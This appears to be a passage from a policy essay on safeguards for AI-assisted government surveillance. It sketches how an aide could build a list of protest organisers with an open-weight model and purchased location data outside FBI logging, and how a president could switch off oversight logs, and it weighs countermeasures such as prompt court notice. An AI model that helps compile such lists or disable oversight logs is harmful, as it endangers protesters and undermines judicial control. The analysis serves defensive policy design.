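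The aide may not need the FBI. Organisers of large demonstrations in Washington usually apply to the National Park Service for a permit, and the application names a contact. Social media posts would supply more names, and purchased location data could show whose phones were at the planning meetings. An open-weight model on an ordinary office computer could combine all this into a list of names in an afternoon. The FBI's safeguards would record none of this work. They would apply only if someone used the list to search the Bureau's databases, because the search would contain an American's name.

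A determined president could also attack the safeguards directly. The engineers who run the software work for the executive branch, so the president could order them to switch it off and have them dismissed if they refused. Government lawyers could write a secret opinion that the president's powers as commander-in-chief override the logging law, as they did with FISA in 2001. The court would see that the fingerprints had stopped, but it would not know what the agency searched for afterwards. Judges could order the agency to restart the log, and Congress could cut off the agency's funding, but both would take time.

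Forethought concedes that someone trying to seize power could remove some of its proposed safeguards. It argues that the safeguards would still help, partly because other powerful people would resist losing their share of control, and partly because many people abuse power only when it is easy. The second reason applies to the aide, because an official who has to sign a false statement that a judge can read may tell the aide to forget the idea.

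It applies less well to a determined president. The judges and legislators who noticed that the log had stopped might also be unable to discuss it publicly. Congress could address this in advance by requiring the court to announce any interruption within a day. The announcement would not reveal what the agency had been searching for, so the president would have little excuse for keeping the interruption secret.
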